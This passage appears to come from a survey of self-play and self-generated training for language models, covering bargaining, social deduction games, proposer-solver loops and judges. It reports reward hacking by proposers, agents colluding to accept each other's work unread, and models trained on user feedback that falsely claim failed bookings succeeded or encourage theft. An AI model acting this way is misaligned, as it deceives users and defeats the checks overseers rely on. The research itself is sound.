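A scripted agent creates a different problem because it never adapts. Suppose a scripted bargainer refuses two unreasonable demands and accepts the third. Asking three times for every item then earns 10 points, compared with 6 for a fair split, so selection will favour the repeated demand. If only one person in ten would give in, the same strategy would average 1 point against people. If the opponent were a copy instead, later copies might learn to refuse every time, because players who give in score badly and their trajectories drop out of the training set.

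In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on three zero-sum games (tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game), then tested them on other games and on reasoning problems. A model trained against random moves collapsed. Models trained against a fixed language model improved at first and then levelled off, while models trained by self-play kept improving. One model's win rate against its fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5% during training.

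The researchers interpret that rise as exploitation of a static opponent. It could also be ordinary learning, since a player that improves in general will beat the same opponent more often. The better evidence of exploitation is that progress on the other tests levelled off. The self-play model's win rate against a slightly older version of itself stayed between 50% and 52%, but this shows little, because two nearly identical players should each win about half their games.

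When one model plays both sides, an advantage of the role can look like skill. The first player in tic-tac-toe wins more often, so a filter that keeps above-average results would select more of that player's games even if both sides played equally well. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each result with the average for the same role. Without the correction, noise in the training signal made the model drift even though it had found no exploit. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

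The strength of the opponent matters too. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model play 1,000 episodes of each of six games against opponents ranging from random moves to a tree-search program. They calculated the win rate of games in which each move was played. They trained the model to imitate moves with a win rate above 50%, and then used KTO with those moves as good examples and the others as bad ones.

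Before training, the model won 57% of its games against random moves, about half against a copy of itself, and from 35% down to 5% against increasingly strong search programs. Games against the copy gave the best training data. They had the most varied moves and a balance of good and bad ones, whereas games against a much stronger opponent had few winning moves to learn from. Duplicating examples from the search games to match the amount of self-play data made the results worse. Self-play training raised the model's win rate from 28% to 55% against GPT-4, but only from 6% to 11% against the strongest search program.

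In both experiments, self-play worked better than training against a single fixed opponent. However, both used games whose rules decided the winner, and most of these games were strictly competitive, the kind for which theory supports self-play.

### Bargaining with copies and with people

Liao and colleagues ran the loop described earlier, in which GPT-3.5 plays a copy and learns from its above-average games, on competitive, mixed and cooperative versions of the bargaining game. Between the three versions they changed only what counted as a player's score:

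$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

$X$ is the value of the player's own items and $Y$ is the value of the partner's. When $\lambda = 0$, the game is semi-competitive because players care only about their own items but still need a deal. When $\lambda = 1$, the game is cooperative because they share one score, and when $\lambda = -1$, it is strictly competitive. The highest possible score is 19 in the cooperative version and 10 in the other two.

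They also invited 60 online workers, whose pay depended mostly on the points they scored, and collected 1,175 conversations between people and models. In the last two rows of this table, an outcome is efficient if neither player could have got more without the other getting less.

| | Semi-competitive, before and after | Cooperative, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
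| Score with a person | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Agreement with a copy | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Agreement with a person | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Efficient outcome with a copy | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Efficient outcome with a person | 8.9% → 49.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

Most of the improvement carried over to games with people, which is good evidence that self-play can work in games where it isn't guaranteed to. In the cooperative game, the model's score with people started high because they could suggest which items it should propose. That score peaked at 11.6 and had begun to fall before the tenth round.

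After ten rounds, about 4% of semi-competitive games between copies ended without a deal, compared with nearly a quarter of games with people. Some of those failures were human error, such as not reading very long messages to the end, though the models' writing such long messages was also part of the problem. The widest gap was in cooperative play, where copies reached an efficient outcome in 89.6% of games, compared with only 38.0% when models played with people. In semi-competitive play, the rates of efficient outcomes were almost the same. Copies may have relied on shared habits where cooperation mattered most, which would fit this pattern, but human error could also explain part of it.

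Self-play failed in the strictly competitive version of the game, even though its guarantees are for zero-sum games. A player can always secure zero by refusing to agree, so an optimal player never needs a deal, and few games produced a positive score to learn from. The researchers therefore also kept games that ended in a valid agreement with a score of zero. The model then reached agreement with its copy more often, but it did not improve in the 100 games it played against GPT-4 after each round. About 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal.

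The model had learned to submit its proposal backwards, listing the items its opponent should receive. Suppose the pool contains three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that Alice gets two books and Bob gets the rest. If each submits the other's share, the two proposals still add up to the pool, and the program accepts them. A person playing against the model would submit their own share, so both proposals would list the same items and both players would score zero. Liao and colleagues think that with so few successful games to learn from, an undesirable strategy could easily dominate the training data. This is the light-signal problem in an actual training run, where the loop amplified a convention because only a copy of the model had to understand it.

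Even in the successful versions, the model learned little strategy. In semi-competitive games with people, the correlation between the number of training rounds and the score was 0.29. Among games that ended in a deal, it was −0.04, so later models reached more deals but not better ones. In games between copies, counting only those that ended in a deal lowered the correlation just from 0.44 to 0.34, so the deals themselves improved slightly with copies but not with people.

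Liao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, several reasons why the gains carried over as well as they did. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to itself, and better language models may be less prone to this. A model trained on text by many writers may also play more like a population than like a single partner. The main experiment used only GPT-3.5, because the open models they tried, Mixtral and Llama 2, scored above zero too rarely to improve after the first round.

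### Language drift

The successful runs also changed how the model talked. Over the rounds, conversations in the semi-competitive game became shorter and used a smaller vocabulary, while those in the cooperative game became much longer and their vocabulary held steady or grew. Liao and colleagues suggest that cooperative players benefit from sharing everything, including their exact point values, while long arguments between competitors tend to go wrong and end without a deal. The filter removes those failed games, so the model learns to keep competitive conversations short.

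These conversations were still in ordinary English. Liao and colleagues write that earlier agents that learned to communicate through self-play invented codes people could not interpret, and that even agents that started from human language gradually moved away from it. The score of a bargaining game doesn't depend on whether an outsider could follow the conversation, so a phrase that confuses people doesn't lower the score as long as the copy responds to it correctly.

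Lewis and colleagues met this problem in 2017 with the original version of the bargaining game. When they updated both agents, the language diverged from human language, so they froze one and regularly mixed in training on human conversations. That kept the language readable, but it let the other agent exploit the frozen one's tendency to compromise, as described earlier. Freezing a partner keeps it from joining in a private code but also from correcting its weaknesses, so many later projects let both players learn and add a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a model of human text.

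### Warm starts

If good behaviour is rare at the start, selection may reinforce some other behaviour first. A *warm start* avoids this by fine-tuning the model on games played by people, a scripted agent or a stronger model before self-play begins. Liao and colleagues tried this with 300 human games that ended in a deal, and with a similar number of games between copies of GPT-4. In each cell, the first number is the model's score with a copy of itself and the second is its score with a person.

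| | Human games, semi-competitive | GPT-4 games, semi-competitive | GPT-4 games, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before training | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 4.7 |
| After the warm start | 5.3 / 4.8 | 5.5 / 4.2 | 11.3 / 11.0 |
| After one round of self-play | 6.0 / 5.3 | 5.5 / 4.7 | 11.0 / 11.7 |
| After two rounds | 6.2 / 5.7 | 5.8 / 5.8 | 11.4 / 11.7 |
| After three rounds | 6.1 / 5.5 | 5.6 / 3.6 | 10.8 / 10.5 |

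Training on the human games alone brought the model to 4.8 points with people, about the same as ten rounds of self-play without a warm start. Two rounds of self-play then added nearly a point. The third round lowered every score. In the middle column, the score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6, but a developer who monitored only self-play would have seen the score with a copy fall by just 0.2, which could easily be noise.

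A teacher can also be too strong. Zhang, Rong and colleagues had pairs of equally strong search programs play each other and trained their language model on the moves that tended to win. Results improved as the programs got stronger, up to a point, and then declined. The researchers think a large gap in skill makes the teacher's strategy hard to learn from. They got the best results from a weak program that simulated only five continuations per move. Self-play after this initial training added another 2.4 percentage points against the strongest program.

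Warm starts pass on the teacher's bad habits as well as its skills. If one per cent of the human bargainers had made false claims, the model would begin self-play making them much more often than the one in a thousand assumed earlier, and the judge would reward them from the first round. Developers can reduce this risk by checking the starting data, which is easier with 300 games than with thousands of new trajectories every round.

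### Opponent pools and past checkpoints

Since training against a single partner of either kind causes problems, developers can draw partners from a pool. Including past checkpoints means the model keeps facing its old strategies, as in fictitious play, and fixed opponents with different styles add behaviour that the model's own history may not contain. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing agent raced its own past versions 75% of the time. There were about 55 of these by the end of training, and recent ones were more likely to be chosen. The rest of the time, it raced one of 20 fixed opponents, four of which had learned to drive fast while ignoring other racers.

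The share of fixed opponents in a pool can fall as checkpoints are added. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several recipes for training an agent on a card game over 1.25 million games. In one recipe, the agent played at least half its games against fixed opponents throughout training. Another recipe used the same pool without this minimum, and its agents did worst when they later played against language models. The agents themselves were not language models.

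There is little direct evidence from language models. Zhang, Rong and colleagues trained a model for three rounds, first against itself and then against its previous version. Performance improved for two rounds and declined slightly in the third. They suspect that repeated training narrowed the model's range of strategies. The model faced only one opponent in each round, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a varied pool of opponents would have prevented the decline.

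The selection rule can also undo the benefit of a pool of partners. Suppose demanding every item scores 10 against one weak partner in ten and 0 against the rest, while a fair offer always scores 6. With a threshold of 6, the demand passes a tenth as often as the fair offer and soon dies out. Under best-of-16, with a random partner for each attempt, a demand that meets the weak partner beats every fair offer in its group. While the demand is rare, its share grows by about 60% a round. It levels off near 67% of games, even though it averages only 1 point.

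Developers can avoid this by comparing only attempts against the same partner, or by scoring behaviour on its average over many games. Zhang, Rong and colleagues used the second method, calculating a win rate for each move. That works in small games, where the same position recurs, but long conversations almost never repeat. No pool of partners can correct a flaw in the judge, because a false claim that the judge marks as true scores 10 with every partner.

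### When wins and losses teach little

With more players, it is harder to tell from the final result what any one of them did. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies games such as Werewolf and Avalon, where players with hidden roles talk, accuse each other and vote. One player was trained by reinforcement learning while the others were fixed language models. The reward was 1 if the trained player's side won and 0 otherwise.

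The results were unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and most of the other games showed little lasting improvement. Secret Hitler, where formal elections and policies give clearer evidence of who is on which side, did best and ended at 0.63.

Filtering for wins would also be unreliable. Suppose a useful way of arguing appears in half of all games and raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. It will then appear in 52.4% of the wins. If developers keep 50 winning games, chance typically moves that share by about 7 percentage points, so the useful way of arguing would still become rarer in about a third of rounds.

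More specific rewards worked better. Rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for identifying hidden teams in Avalon raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78%. In another task, five models earned a reward when their public message moved the group's vote on a proposed team in a chosen direction. The share of votes that went the intended way rose by 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

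One role in Avalon, the Assassin, did improve from wins and losses alone. The Assassin can win at the end by naming a particular hidden player, so the result depends heavily on one inference. It also learned to say very little before that point, often just agreeing briefly with the others, because most conversation had no effect on its score.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained all the players on one side together, with rewards for working out roles and influencing votes. The win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. Part of that gain may come from learning the opponents' weaknesses, because the opponents were pretrained models. The influence reward also needs care outside a game, because it encourages changing people's decisions whether or not the argument is true. In one of the tasks, the trained player's job was to direct suspicion away from a werewolf it knew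 about.

### Agents that accept each other's work

Two copies can also learn to be lenient with each other. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a game designed by Shi and colleagues to study pairs of agents that each solve a task and then check the other's work. The rule is to accept the work only after reading the partner's complete work log. The logs are too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. The agents then learn whether the work was correct and earn points if their verdict matched.

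The partner's work is correct about 87% of the time, so accepting it unread earns 8.7 points on average, while following the rule and rejecting it earns 1.3. The agents did not break the rule in the first episode. After feedback marked several of their rejections as wrong, they interpreted the rule more loosely in their private notes and began to accept. Over ten episodes, two copies of Qwen3.6-27B both accepted without the log 65% of the time. The agents' behavior changed through their memory of earlier episodes, without any change to their weights.

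Fine-tuning on the verdicts that earned points would make the habit permanent. Accepting would pass the filter 87% of the time and rejecting 13%, so each round would multiply the odds of accepting by 6.7. An ideal learner that broke the rule in 1% of cases would break it in 75% after three rounds. A penalty for accepting faulty work is not a reliable fix, because it has to grow as the agents get better at their tasks. Luo and colleagues calculate that at 87% accuracy, the penalty would have to be about 12 times the reward for a correct acceptance.

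The reward instead depended on whether the agent had evidence for its verdict. An agent without the full log scored 0 for rejecting the work and −1 for accepting it, whether or not the work was correct. With the log, it scored 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. After reinforcement learning on 192 interactions, both agents accepted work without the log in only 1% of episodes, and they solved their own tasks about as often as before. When the trained model received the full log, it still accepted the work in 92% of cases.

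The researchers then paired a trained agent with an untrained one, a form of cross-play. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. Its caution therefore didn't depend on having a trained partner. The untrained partner still accepted about as often as before.

Replacing the partner is not enough if the reward stays the same. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) replaced one agent in a pair that accepted each other's faulty work. The new agent rejected such work at first, but while the reward continued, mutual acceptance often returned, even when the new agent was a different model. Stopping the reward did not reliably end mutual acceptance either, because the agents remembered earlier episodes. Erasing both agents' memories did end it. Letting the agents send complete logs also worked, because they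 read the logs and rejected nearly all the faulty work.

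## Self-play in which the model writes its own tasks

People wrote the rules and starting positions for the games described so far, but developers can also have the model write its own tasks. One role, the *proposer*, writes problems, and another, the *solver*, attempts them. Often a single model plays both roles with different prompts. The solver earns a reward for a right answer, and the proposer earns one for a problem the solver finds difficult but not impossible. As the solver improves, old problems earn the proposer less, so training pushes it to write harder ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that existing theory mostly covers adversarial games, whereas these two roles are unequal and partly cooperative.

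Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built such a loop from Python programs. The proposer writes programs and inputs, Python computes the outputs, and the solver has to work out whichever part is hidden. If $\bar s$ is the share of the solver's attempts that are right, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar s = 0 \text{ or } \bar s = 1\\ 1-\bar s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

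The model receives a reward of 0.875 for writing a problem that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, and no reward for one that the solver never gets right. Training used no problems written by people and started from a single program that returned its input. With online reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks.

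### How bad problems can score well

A proposer can create new flaws to exploit, while a player in the bargaining game is limited to those already in the judge, the rules or the partner. The proposer can do this by writing problems for which the judge's verdict doesn't measure the solver's ability. Suppose it writes a program that prints "heads" or "tails" at random. Python runs the program once and stores the result as the right answer. The solver can only guess, so it is right about half the time, and the proposer gets as much reward as it would for a real problem of medium difficulty.

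Zhao and colleagues therefore run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ. The coin-flipping program would still pass half the time, when its two flips match. With ten runs, it would pass once in 512 attempts on average. The researchers also reject programs that fail to run or that use certain risky software packages.

The risk is greater if the proposer also supplies the answer key. A wrong key makes an easy problem look hard, because the solver's correct answers count as mistakes. The solver can also score too easily on some problems, especially if its reward depends on something other than whether its answers are correct.

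### An experiment with a gate

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters more which problems enter the training data or how the model is rewarded for writing and solving them. A single 4-billion-parameter model played both roles. In the main task, the solver had to predict what a Python function would print for a given input. The second task had the same structure but used an artificial language with two whole-number variables and 15 operators, such as addition and maximum. Every valid expression in this language has exactly one output, and the model had no prior knowledge of it. Any failure that appeared in both tasks could not be due to a quirk of Python.

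A *grounded* solver reward compares the answer with the program's real output. With a *self-consistency* reward, the solver answers each problem 16 times, and an answer that appears $k$ times earns $k/16$, whether or not it is right. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight further attempts, measured against the real output if the proposer's reward is grounded and against the output the proposer claimed if it is not.

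The *gate* admits a problem to the training data only if the program runs successfully and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every response that the software can parse gets in. Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations:

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
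| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every run with the gate learned, including those in which the solver never saw a right answer. All four Python runs without the gate ended below 0.01, even when both rewards used real outputs. The gains in the artificial language are less certain, because the test had only 150 problems and chance could shift a score by about 4 percentage points.

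The grounded solvers failed in Python because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. The answer key for such a program is arbitrary, so the solver learns nothing useful from having its answers compared with it. In the artificial language, where each expression has only one possible output, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy even without a gate.

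### Why agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems

Correct calculations on a clear problem all give the same answer, while mistakes tend to give different ones, so agreement is at first a reasonable sign of correctness. On an ambiguous problem, no calculation leads to one particular answer, so a stock answer such as 0 can easily be the most common. If 6 of 16 answers are 0 and the other ten all differ, each 0 earns a reward of 6/16 and each of the others earns 1/16. Training then makes 0 more likely, until all 16 answers are 0 and each earns the full reward.

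The solver can give the same stock answer to any problem, but it has to work out each correct answer separately. A habit learned on ambiguous problems can therefore spread to clear ones. The training algorithm, GRPO, learns only from differences within a group of answers, so once the answers all agree, they provide no training signal. In the Python runs without a gate, the gap between the self-consistency reward and true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that the solver's answers agreed almost perfectly but were almost always wrong.

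Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, bad problems earned higher rewards than clear ones, so the reward didn't limit the bad problems' influence on training. Ambiguity can't fully explain why solvers got worse, because self-consistency solvers also got worse in the artificial language. Without the gate, that language could still supply expressions with no output, such as a division by zero.

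When the solver was rewarded for self-consistency and the gate was off, the Python run collapsed in fewer steps with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner. The solver's reward does not depend on whether its answers are correct, so better problems only speed up the convergence.

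This explanation does not fit well with the claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, and it is based on how quickly two runs collapsed, when both eventually did. The timing of such a collapse can vary a good deal between repeated runs, as *SimHack* found for programming exploits. In the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18. There is stronger evidence that a grounded proposer did not prevent the collapse.

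### A 5% leak

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed fraction of the programs that failed the check through the gate. These runs used the ungrounded proposer and the self-consistency solver. With a 5% leak, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was 0.651 with a 20% leak and 0.004 with a 40% leak.

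The failure took longer to show up on a broader test that included other kinds of problem. With a 40% leak, the model scored 0.329 on it, slightly above the 0.313 it had scored before training. A developer who saw only this score might have thought that training had achieved little, when the model had lost the skill it was training on.

When the check lets through 5% of bad programs, the share of training problems that are bad depends on how many bad programs the model proposes. If half of the proposed programs are bad, about 5% of those admitted are bad, but if 90% are bad, the figure rises to 31%. The proposer also learns from how the solver does on these problems, so the proportion of bad proposals can change during training.

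These figures compare separate runs with different leaks, so they don't show how much warning a developer would get within one run. The closest test kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. The model's accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. Oddly, the run with a 5% leak from the beginning showed no such loss, so chance differences between runs may be large.

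The model eventually stopped improving despite a strict filter on which of the proposer's problems entered the training data. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the problems passed, mainly because few were of a suitable difficulty, and loosening the filter didn't help.

### Training on majority answers

A self-consistency reward can also fail when every problem is sound. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on existing problems without using the answer key. The model answered each problem 32 times, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained with the answer key. On a hard set of competition problems, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By the end, it responded to every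 problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer.

A model that gives the same answer to every question maximizes this reward, because its answers always agree. Shafayat and colleagues avoided this collapse by using fixed majority answers from the original model, which gave similar peak accuracy. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, possibly because the model loses more on easy problems by abandoning what it already knows.

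This result limits Pu and colleagues' conclusion that a strict gate is enough for stability whatever the reward. The competition problems had definite answers, which is what the gate is meant to ensure, yet the model still collapsed. The two experiments differ in their models, problems and lengths, and the penalty for moving away from the original model was ten times stronger in Pu and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps their gated runs would also have collapsed with a weaker penalty or more training.

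### What carries over to rejection sampling and DPO

Both experiments used online reinforcement learning instead of separate rounds of training. The case for a gate carries over most easily to training in rounds, because the gate acts before anything is scored, and a program with a random output has no right answer under any training method. The accuracies and leak thresholds may not carry over.

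The self-consistency reward would also cause trouble in rejection sampling, but how much depends on the selection rule. If developers keep only majority answers, then after one round an ideal learner always gives the majority answer to each problem, even when it is wrong. A threshold on agreement would also change which problems the model learns from. Suppose 8 of 16 answers to a clear problem agree, and 14 of 16 answers to an ambiguous one. A threshold of 0.6 would keep answers only to the ambiguous problem, whereas keeping one answer per problem would give both the same weight.

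DPO would train the model to prefer the majority answer to a minority one. When all the answers agree, there is no pair to train on, so training on that problem stops, as it does with GRPO. Rejection sampling would still train the model to imitate the unanimous answer in every round.

Lucky guesses on random programs may do less harm in rejection sampling than they did with GRPO. This version of GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so it reinforces a single success in 16 attempts about 3.9 times as strongly as it reinforces each success when half the attempts succeed. Rejection sampling doesn't weight successes this way, and problems with few successes supply few examples. But if DPO used one pair per problem, a lucky guess would count as much as a real solution.

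How a grounded proposer affects the speed of collapse is harder to predict, because it depends on how the proposer and solver change together. When training runs in separate rounds, the solver stays fixed while the proposer writes a whole batch of problems. No one has tested this effect or the leak thresholds with rejection sampling or DPO.

### Proposers and solvers trained by imitation

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) is a large-scale example of rejection sampling in both roles. It trained a model to write mathematical statements and prove them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In each of 48 rounds, the prover attempted every statement 32 times and learned from the correct proofs. The proposer learned from those of its statements that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.

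The loop proved 28.5% of a large set of existing statements, compared with 13.2% for the previous best result from expert iteration. It did better because it had more successes to learn from. At one point in a similar experiment with another proof checker, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the statements still unproved were correct, while the prover could prove at least 47% of the statements the model wrote itself.

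Dong and Ma expected the proposer to produce artificially hard statements, so they removed those that were long compared with their shortest proof. They also adjusted the mix of topics to match the unproved statements, and periodically retrained the original model on all the correct proofs found so far. Their results therefore show that imitation can work in both roles with these protections, but don't show what happens without them.

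Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) removed such a protection in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. Their solver also learned by imitating correct Lean proofs, apart from a penalty for very long outputs. The proposer saw an unsolved problem and had to write a simpler, related one, and they trained it by imitation weighted by its reward. When that reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, over 80% of the proposer's problems eventually required a proof that at least one of several claims was true, compared with less than 10% of the original problems. The statements to be proved became nearly ten times as long.

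The proofs were valid, so the Lean checker worked correctly. The proposer exploited its own reward, which measured difficulty, although the goal was to help the solver with the unsolved problems. The proposer supplied far more solvable problems than before, but the solver made less progress on the original ones.

Bailey and colleagues prevented this by having a frozen copy of the model grade each problem for relevance and clarity. They wrote the grader's instructions after reading problems from a long trial run and noting the flaws. The version with grading solved more problems throughout training, and they estimate it would eventually solve 67.1%, compared with 65.5% without grading. This difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in their estimates. Leaving the proposer untrained also avoided the exploit, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer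 could write.

There is no comparable test of DPO. According to Shafayat and colleagues, earlier work that trained on majority answers with DPO or ordinary fine-tuning typically stopped after one or a few rounds, perhaps too early for a collapse to appear. The self-rewarding loop described earlier used DPO, but it rewarded answers, not the writing of problems.

### Rewarding problems for what they teach

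*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how useful a problem would be. It calculates the direction in which training on a solved problem would move the solver's weights, and compares this with the direction for a set of reference problems:

$$r(x) = \cos\big(g(x),\, g_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the solver's loss on problem $x$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient on the reference problems. The reward is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the Python loop from *Absolute Zero*, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward raised average accuracy compared with the difficulty reward, from 56.9% to 58.4% on programming and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. A run that trained only the solver reached 48.0% on mathematics, so the difficulty reward did not improve accuracy there.

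In Lean, the same reward led to a new exploit. The reference was now the solver's proof of a theorem that also appeared in the proposer's prompt, so the proposer could most reliably match the reference's gradient by repeating the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible problems were near copies, many with only the names changed. With the difficulty reward, copies had fallen below 1% by the 40th round.

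Multiplying the difficulty reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original theorem kept the copying rate below 0.5% later in training. With this change, the solver solved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward alone, although the final totals were close (2,031 with the change and 2,010 without it). Rewarding only different wording also eliminated copying, but the solver solved fewer theorems than with the difficulty reward alone.

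## Exploiting the judge: experiments with simulated people and model graders

When no program can score a conversation, the judge is often another language model. It can grade the conversation from outside, or it can play a customer, patient or voter who responds to the trained model. Three experiments from 2024 and 2025 used such judges and then tested whether higher scores came with better behaviour.

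### Learning from GPT-4's ratings

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on conversations between two characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to join a weekend trip. GPT-4 rated how far each character achieved its goal from 0 to 10, and the researchers used these ratings to choose the training data.

The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral on highly rated conversations between two copies of GPT-4. Two copies of the resulting model then generated ten conversations for each of 100 tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the top 20% for each task. This second step is rejection sampling on self-play, although it ran for only one round. In preliminary trials, repeated rounds with a rising threshold had improved results only marginally.

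For the test, each model worked through 14 hard tasks with GPT-3.5 as its partner. GPT-4 and human raters both scored 28 conversations per model for goal completion. The last column shows the correlation between their scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
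| After self-training only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| After imitating GPT-4, then self-training | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 rated the final model almost level with itself, but human raters put the model about a point behind GPT-4. GPT-4 gave every model, including itself, a higher score than people did, but it overrated the final model by more than twice as much as it overrated itself.

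Most of this extra overrating came from the first step, imitating GPT-4, which widened the difference from 0.36 to 1.27. Self-training then added only 0.15. One plausible explanation is that Mistral learned GPT-4's style of speaking more fully than its ability to get results, and that GPT-4 gave it credit for the style. The ratings don't show which behaviour GPT-4 overrated, so they are evidence that the judge became less accurate rather than evidence of a particular exploit.

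Human ratings also rose at each step, so this was not over-optimisation. However, the sample was only 28 conversations. By Wang and colleagues' own tests, the human raters' preference for GPT-4 over the final model could be due to chance, and so could the improvement they saw from self-training. GPT-4 also rated a larger set of 140 conversations on the same hard tasks and gave the final model 5.34 and itself 5.92. On that set, self-training after imitation added only 0.09 points, compared with 0.89 on the smaller set.

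Some qualities improved even though they played no part in the selection. Human raters found the final model more believable than the original, better at building relationships and less likely to break social rules. Its partner, GPT-3.5, also got better at achieving its own goal, with an average score of 5.55, compared with 2.98 when paired with the original Mistral and 3.64 with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues think the two sides were reaching more agreements that satisfied both. The final model may also have given way more easily, since its partner now scored higher than it did.

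### When the user believes a false report

The judge in the next experiment was a simulated user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already gone through safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with KTO, which learns from single ratings, and repeated the cycle until the score stopped rising. There were four settings:

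| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | Claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
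| Politics | Asks about a politicised topic in a way that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.

The booking setting resembles the bargaining game with a judge that believes each player's report. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted that the booking had failed, and higher ones when it said the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would eventually find out that it had failed, but by then the positive rating would already be in the training data.

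The original model almost never behaved in these ways, apart from some cases in the advice setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In the growth formulas described earlier, an exploit is either present or absent, whereas here it seems to have developed gradually. A slightly more encouraging reply earns a slightly better rating, and training on it makes even more encouraging replies likely enough to appear in the next round. Developers who searched the first round's data for outright lies or open encouragement of theft might therefore find none, even though selection had already begun to favour them.

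The result does not seem to depend on one model or on KTO. Williams and colleagues also found large increases in harmful behaviour with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. In preliminary experiments, they fine-tuned only on the best conversations, which amounts to rejection sampling, and saw similar behaviour emerge more slowly and less reliably. They report no figures for that comparison.

The researchers also asked a model trained in the therapy setting to write private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. The training conversations contained no such reasoning, so selection can't have favoured it directly. The model had learned only the replies and produced justifications to fit them. This evidence comes from reading examples, and the researchers had to use what they call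 a very extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning.

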